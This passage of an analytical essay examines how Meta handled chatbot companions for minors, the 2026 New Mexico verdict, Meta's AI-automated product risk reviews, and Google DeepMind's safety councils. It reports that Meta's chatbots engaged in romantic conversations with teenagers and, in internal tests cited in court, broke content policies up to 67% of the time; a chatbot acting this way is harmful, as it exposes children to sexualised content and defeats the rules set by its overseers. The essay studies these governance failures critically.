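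Zuckerberg was less receptive to other limits. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to stress choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark's decision". According to the same exchange, staff were working on romance chatbots that would be open to people under 18.

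Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach was unwise. He worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations. Senator Edward Markey had already asked Zuckerberg in 2023 to keep minors off the chatbots, according to a September 2025 letter from Markey's office.

| Possible restriction | Who raised it | What Zuckerberg reportedly decided |
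|---|---|---|
| No romantic under-18 characters for adults | Sinha and Davis | Agreed |
| No explicit conversations with minors | Safety staff had objected to sexual companions generally | Agreed, at least for younger teenagers |
| Parental controls to turn the chatbots off | Unnamed staff | Rejected |
| No romantic conversations with minors | Clegg had doubts about the whole approach | Unclear, but staff were building chatbots that allowed them |
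| No companions for minors | Markey | Unclear |

Safety staff wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. In the messages Reuters described, none of them recommended the stricter measure of keeping minors off the companions altogether.

The filing cites nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so all the evidence about his views is second-hand. The meeting summary is probably the most reliable source. The words "less restrictive than proposed" imply that someone had given him a stricter proposal, but the reported extracts do not include it, and the only specific change in them concerns adults.

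Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said even the selected messages showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. That is a fair reading of the February message, but his response does not address the claim about parental controls.

After Reuters published the content standards, Meta began to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder. In January 2026, days before the state's filing, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had a new version. The removal went further than anything the safety staff are known to have asked for two years earlier.

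### What the court decided

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to tell young users about the risks of its platforms. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the rest of the case without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mainly to fund treatment for young people.

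Most of the evidence concerned Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid wrote that Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He thought the company should have expected this. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor.

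The order is stricter than the position the February message attributed to Zuckerberg, which covered explicit conversations and perhaps only younger teenagers. But Biedscheid made no finding about what the safety staff recommended or what Zuckerberg decided. He had earlier removed Zuckerberg personally as a defendant, according to KOB 4's *New Mexico judge denies Meta’s request to dismiss lawsuit*. Jurors watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition in March, but it is unclear whether it dealt with the chatbots. The claim that he overruled his safety staff is therefore still an allegation, though some documents support it.

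A stricter rule alone might not have protected many children. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, and others may have been much better. Still, an executive who approves a ban on explicit conversations may believe he has chosen a safe option when the chatbots often break it, so a proposal for a new rule should include the failure rate.

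The state also wanted an outside monitor for child safety. Biedscheid refused, partly because the monitor would have decided both what to measure and what level of harm was acceptable. A company needs to know in advance what a court requires, but the freedom to choose its own questions would have made the monitor more independent than any review body in the company cases. Instead, Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it is dissatisfied.

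Hay, Knauth and Jones reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) that Meta would appeal. Torrez said the appeal could take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

### Hidden options and rejected options

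A review body can keep an option from the decision-maker, or the decision-maker can see the option and reject it. Jesse Moore never heard the engineers' objections to launching Challenger, while Michael Griffin overruled his safety chief's objections to launching Discovery.

On parental controls, Zuckerberg's position looks more like Griffin's. Staff argued for the controls and, by their account, he decided against them. If so, the staff did their job, and a better summary would probably not have changed the outcome. Changing it would have taken someone with the power to overrule him, and he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

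The phrase "stating Mark's decision" leaves some doubt, however, about whether Zuckerberg made the decision himself. The staff who wanted parental controls heard about it from product leaders who opposed the controls. Those leaders may have reported it accurately, or they may have applied a general remark about being less restrictive to a measure that Zuckerberg had hardly considered. Intermediaries can distort a leader's decisions as well as the advice meant for him, and an employee who hears that the chief executive has decided is unlikely to ask him whether it is true.

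The reported messages also don't show how anyone described parental controls to Zuckerberg. He may have seen a careful comparison of several versions, or heard one sentence about a feature that would delay the launch. The proposal for the meeting on 20 February would be the best evidence, if it covered the controls.

Staff may also have left out stronger measures because they expected Zuckerberg to refuse. Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, relays a report that he wanted more engaging chatbots after cautious ones had seemed "boring". If his staff knew this, they may have thought it pointless to propose keeping teenagers off the companions, much as British modellers doubted that ministers would accept a lockdown. This is a guess, but it would explain why the strictest option appears only in a senator's letter.

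Meta says its senior staff did not know what their departments had approved in the content standards. If so, the review failed. I find Meta's account believable for the example of the eight-year-old, but harder to believe for teenagers, because by March 2024 employees were already discussing romance chatbots for people under 18 as current work.

### Reviews by questionnaire

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new products and features. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and immediately receive a decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements and launch. People would review only some projects,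 for instance when the risks were new or the team asked for help.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that teams had sometimes treated earlier self-assessments as a box-ticking exercise and missed significant problems.

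A standard form can determine which options are available before anyone has discussed the product. Suppose a team building a chatbot must state on a form whether people under 18 can use it, whether it filters explicit content, and whether users can report a bad answer. If the team answers yes to all three, it might have to add a warning label and an age check. The team adds both and launches the chatbot. Nobody has considered parental controls, because they are not in the form's questions or on the system's list of requirements.

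Three yes-or-no questions allow only eight sets of answers. More questions would allow more, but if the system can only pick from a fixed list, it can't produce a requirement that its designers left off, whereas somebody in a meeting can suggest a measure that nobody had planned for. The person who writes the form drafts part of the advice on every product that goes through it, usually without knowing what those products will be.

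Past decisions can also become permanent in this way. If the designers built their list from measures the company had accepted before, a measure that an executive once rejected for one product would be missing from the reviews of all later ones, and the later teams would not know that anyone had proposed it. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, though there is no evidence that it happened to parental controls at Meta.

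The product team also describes its own product, so if its answers determine whether the risk counts as low, they also determine whether a person reviews the project at all. A vague worry, like the one OpenAI's testers had about the GPT-4o update, does not fit a yes-or-no question.

Forms have advantages, though. Every team answers the same questions, and nobody can pressure a form in a late-night phone call the way Marshall's managers pressured Thiokol. A form can also require an extra option, as the British Treasury's guidance requires business as usual. Meta could make every team describe a version of its product that excludes minors.

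Little is known about how the system has worked since. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation took over more of the work. That suggests the plan went ahead, but Meta has apparently not published how many reviews the system handles, how often it requires changes or how often a person overrules it.

### Google DeepMind's councils

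Google DeepMind has published the names of the leaders of its two review councils, but apparently not full lists of members. It named Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior executive for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led a second council on extreme risks from very advanced AI. Under the 2025 versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. This sounds like a veto, which OpenAI's SAG does not have, but the framework does not explain who could overrule the body or what happens when its members disagree. There seems to be no public record of a contested decision by either council,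 so outsiders cannot tell whether either has ever stopped a release that DeepMind's leaders wanted.
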